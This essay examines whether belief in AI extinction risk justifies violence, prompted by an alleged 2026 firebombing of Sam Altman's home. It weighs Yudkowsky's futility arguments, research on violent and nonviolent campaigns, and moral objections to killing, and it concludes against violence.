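Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan that morning at OpenAI's headquarters, where, prosecutors say, he had threatened to burn down the building. The federal complaint alleges that he travelled to California to kill the head of an AI company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reported that court papers also allege that he opposed AI and had written that it threatened humanity.

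He faces two federal charges, one over explosives and one over an unregistered firearm. Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges* lists eight California charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home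 appears* (2026).

Stop AI and Pause AI condemned the attack. Pause AI told the authorities that the accused was not a member, though he had posted on its online forum two years earlier, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026).

If the prosecutors are right about his motive, one believer turned to violence because of his belief, but if the defence is right, illness may explain more than belief does. Either way, one case is little evidence of how the belief affects people in general. If ten million Americans seriously feared extinction from AI and killed at roughly the national rate of five homicides per 100,000 people a year, they would commit about 500 homicides a year for ordinary reasons. A single alleged attack that killed nobody doesn't suggest that they are unusually violent, though the belief could still make a few of them more violent.

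### Whether violence would lower the risk

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the third premise is false. A superintelligence could kill people anywhere, whichever country built it, so a ban must cover every country to save anyone. When politicians asked him about their proposed national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence in a data centre abroad could kill them just as easily. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

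He argues that attacks on individuals fail for a related reason. If the head of a leading laboratory tried to close it, the owners would appoint someone else. If a whole company gave up, its researchers would join competitors, who would also buy the chips it no longer wanted. No researcher holds a unique secret, and if the person about to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

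Closing one coal-fired power station at least reduces climate damage a little, but Yudkowsky points out that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. On his view everyone would still die, slightly later, and the delay would be less than 5% because researchers work in parallel. If progress depended on the square root of the number of researchers, for example, losing 5% of them would stretch a ten-year project by about three months:

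10 ÷ √0.95 ≈ 10.26 years

So a greater fear of extinction doesn't strengthen the case for violence. Yudkowsky gives the example of a parent who suspects her child has terminal cancer. However sure she becomes, killing puppies won't cure it. One reader thought this example missed how an attacker reasons, since puppies have nothing to do with cancer but an AI executive does contribute to the race. The reader suggested comparing the attacker to a man who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from returning. This comparison is fairer to the attacker, but killing smokers still wouldn't prevent that.

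Replaceability alone does not refute the premise. People who campaign for a pause value time because governments could use it to agree on a ban. Even three months might help. The premise fails only if violence lowers the chance of a ban by more than the delay raises it. If the extra months raised the chance of a worldwide ban by 0.1 percentage points and public revulsion lowered it by one point, the attack would make extinction more likely. Nobody has measured either figure, so the case depends on how strong the backlash would be.

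*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an online essay, gives many reasons to expect a strong backlash against violence. Politicians would cancel meetings with campaigners, and cautious researchers would avoid a field that the public associated with extremists. AI companies could cite security as a reason to end outside audits, and might treat worried employees as threats. China's government, whose support a worldwide ban would need, does not tolerate violence by private groups and might refuse to deal with the movement. The essay also addresses people who think they have nothing left to lose. Even if the chance of extinction is already 98%, violence could raise it to 99%, which would halve humanity's chance of survival.

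These are plausible forecasts, but the essay cites no studies to support them, and some of them conflict. According to the essay, intimidation probably couldn't change the course of AI development, yet frightened executives would speed it up. One commenter said that radical environmental groups seemed to have had little effect on mainstream climate campaigners, because people could tell them apart. Another pointed out that supporters of violence were unlikely to correct the essay's mistakes. The essay's author admitted leaving out the best case for the other side, for fear that somebody would take it out of context. That was sensible, but it makes the lack of published replies poor evidence that the essay is right.

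An attacker might also hope to frighten people out of the industry, as another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested. A company can't easily replace an executive if candidates are afraid to apply. But an attacker would have to frighten thousands of researchers in several countries, whose employers and governments can pay for protection. A threat also works best when people know how to avoid the harm, and someone acting alone can't promise that those who resign will be safe from other attackers.

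Yudkowsky also points out that some accelerationists taunt believers in the risk for not being violent. If these accelerationists thought violence would stop AI, he argues, they would be afraid to provoke it. He may be right about anyone who actually wants an attack, but many of those who taunt believers probably just want to win an argument.

### Comparisons of violent and peaceful campaigns

Yudkowsky also says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, especially in countries with a functioning police force. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Every campaign sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it fully achieved its aim within a year of its peak and clearly helped bring about the result.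 About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap largely to the number of participants. More people are willing to join a strike than a guerrilla army, and nonviolent campaigns had on average about four times as many participants as violent ones. Soldiers are also more reluctant to shoot at a large crowd, because it is more likely to include their friends and relatives.

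Critics doubt that the choice of method explains the whole difference. Suppose that campaigns against weak governments succeed 60% of the time and campaigns against strong ones 20% of the time, whether or not they use violence. If 80% of peaceful campaigns face weak governments, but only 20% of violent ones do, the success rates will be

peaceful: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

violent: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

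Violence makes no difference in this invented example, yet the figures come close to the real result. Chenoweth and Stephan compared campaigns against similar kinds of government and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but they could adjust only for differences they could measure. Historians may also overlook peaceful movements that the police crushed early, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it was.

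Chenoweth and Stephan's classification of campaigns is disputed too. They count the first Palestinian intifada as mainly nonviolent, although young people threw stones at soldiers throughout it. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied 103 undemocratic countries in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), and found that riots and other unarmed violence made political liberalisation more likely. If they are right, the original comparison is better evidence about the difference between armed and unarmed campaigns than about the difference between violent and nonviolent ones. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that both violent and nonviolent campaigns had succeeded less often since 2010, with success rates below 34% for nonviolent campaigns and around 8% for violent ones.

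A mostly peaceful movement can also have a violent fringe, which is closer to the situation of AI campaigners. In a 2015 study of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that an armed movement alongside a campaign did not improve its chances of success, and seemed to harm it indirectly by reducing participation. But in online experiments about animal rights and climate campaigns, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that a radical group's extreme tactics made people more favourable to a moderate group in the same movement, which looked reasonable by comparison. Those experiments measured opinions of the groups just after people had read about them, so they do not show whether a government would negotiate a treaty after an attempted murder.

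In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms looked at 28 groups that the United States listed as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy aims. These groups were organised, and some had thousands of fighters. A lone attacker has less to bargain with and no way to stop the violence in return for a concession.

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about how much the research proves. One, who had reviewed studies of protest, was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work but saw only a 40% chance that it backfires. Another replied that nobody wants to publish a paper saying that violent protest works, and that violent movements that win can play down the violence in their own histories. The second reader cited former members of the Weather Underground, an American militant group of the 1970s, who later found good university jobs, as an example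 of violence going unpunished. A third answered that those careers hadn't helped the group's cause. The evidence gives a believer good reason to expect that violence would not help, but weaker reason to be sure that it would always do harm.

### Whether any means is justified

The second premise is much easier to reject. Taken literally, it would permit killing a million people to lower the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion. Even a strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, counts the harm an act does as well as the harm it prevents, as the expected-harm test requires. A more careful premise would say that a means is justified if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and no better means is available. But the third premise would then have to say that violence is better than lobbying, lawsuits and protest once every side effect is counted. The revised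 argument applies only to believers who accept both premises, and very few seem to accept that violence is better.

Most people also think that some acts wrong the victim even when they would produce a better outcome overall. In a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Almost everyone thinks she must not do it. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* explains this by treating rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. A believer who accepts such constraints can consistently think extinction is the worst possible outcome and still refuse to kill anyone to prevent it.

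The critic can reply that extinction is different. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and many philosophers who defend rights accept such an exception. But even under a generous exception, the act must be closely linked to preventing the catastrophe. The exception might cover killing one person if that would certainly save everyone, but it does not cover an attack that would probably change nothing, on a person who may sincerely think the work is safe.

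*Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), by Brad Hooker, offers another reason to refuse. Hooker judges an act by the rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. His code forbids killing the innocent but also includes a duty to prevent disasters, which can sometimes override other rules. The critic might say that this duty applies to extinction. But Hooker asks what would happen if a whole society learned the rule, including its most frightened and least stable members. If the rule let people kill whenever they sincerely expected a catastrophe, they would kill over many imagined catastrophes for each real one. Yudkowsky defends a ban on murder for a similar reason in his 2008 essay on corrupted hardware.

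### Whether a refusal based on futility would last

Someone who rejects violence only because it wouldn't work might change her mind if a single laboratory gained a long lead and depended on one irreplaceable scientist. Her neighbours could reasonably find this unsettling, because their safety from her would depend on her current view of the AI industry.

One of Yudkowsky's readers thought the objection stops applying even sooner. The reader expected people with no other recourse to act in self-defence, and denied that sane people should always refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. This overlooks the lawful recourse people still have in working democracies, but it shows that the futility argument does not persuade everyone who shares Yudkowsky's fear.

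Yudkowsky can reply that the relevant facts are unlikely to change soon, because many companies and countries are competing to build the same thing. If they did change, the law would usually become more effective too, because a legislature or a court can stop one laboratory in one country far more easily than an industry spread across several. The hard case is a secret project run by the government, which neither the courts nor the voters may be able to stop.

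Most people's objections to violence depend on the facts. Nearly everyone except pacifists would use force against a gunman if it were the only way to save a child. A critic who asks a believer "But what if it would work?" would probably also accept violence in some other imaginary emergency. So a conditional answer does not show that believers are more dangerous than other people.

The rule-based reply is more reassuring to other people because a person's refusal to kill then doesn't depend on her thinking that a scientist is easy to replace. A frightened person is a bad judge of whether an exceptional case has arrived, so she does better to decide beforehand that she will not kill, and to distrust any later argument that this time is different. R. M. Hare recommended something similar in *Moral Thinking* (1981), even though he was a utilitarian. He wanted people to learn firm everyday principles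 and feel deeply reluctant to break them, because under pressure they lack the time and impartiality to calculate well.

Few prominent believers in extinction risk reject violence only because it would be futile. Yudkowsky says he concentrates on futility because moral arguments would leave some readers unmoved, whereas "It would not work" is an answer to everyone. That makes sense for discouraging someone who no longer listens to moral objections. But futility is a poor explanation of why murder is wrong, and a campaigner who gives no other reason makes the charge that believing in the risk commits a person to violence seem more plausible than it is.

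### Who is responsible for an attack

Shortly after the attack, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He mentioned an "incendiary article", which SFist took to be an unflattering profile in the New Yorker. He also said that fear of AI was justified, welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. Other critics blame the warnings of extinction themselves. Techdirt's opinion piece on Stop AI had called one activist's radicalisation a wake-up call for "doomer" rhetoric. Some people call such warnings "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes an attack likely, although no one can predict who will carry it out.

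*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepts that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to be peaceful, and points out that they do ask. Yudkowsky argues that no movement can succeed every time, because some of the people who hear any message are mentally ill. He thinks it would be foolish to let the least stable listener decide what everyone else may discuss. He also thinks silence would be harmful because AI is already dangerous, citing Anthropic's Mythos model, which found critical security flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers.

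Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the American government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A general warning about AI falls far short of that standard. But legally protected speech can still be morally careless, to varying degrees. A researcher who says that AI might cause extinction is making a claim that others can check. A speaker who calls named programmers murderers, and tells a crowd that every peaceful method has failed, supplies much of the reasoning that an attacker would need. David Krueger was urging non-violent action when he compared AI companies to gunmen, but a listener could easily conclude from the comparison that violence is justified.

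The same standard applies to people who make the consistency charge. They tell believers that sincerity requires violence, which is the very conclusion an unstable believer should not draw. Yudkowsky notices this but doesn't press the point, because he thinks opponents have a right to say what they believe. He objects more strongly to the accelerationists who openly goad people.

He also understands why the public blames a movement for its violent members. Otherwise its leaders could send out assassins, disown them afterwards and keep the benefit. But if the public punishes a movement for every attack, however firmly its leaders forbade it, the movement's opponents gain by provoking one. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* raises the concern that opponents could even stage an attack themselves. It would be fairer to judge a movement by what its leaders said beforehand, whether they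 reported threats they knew about, and how they treated members who talked about violence.

If the warnings alone were to blame, the AI companies would be to blame too, since several of their chief executives have said publicly that AI could cause extinction. If campaigners stopped speaking out to avoid inspiring an attack, a frightened person could still read the executives' statements, but would hear from fewer people who share the fear and reject violence.
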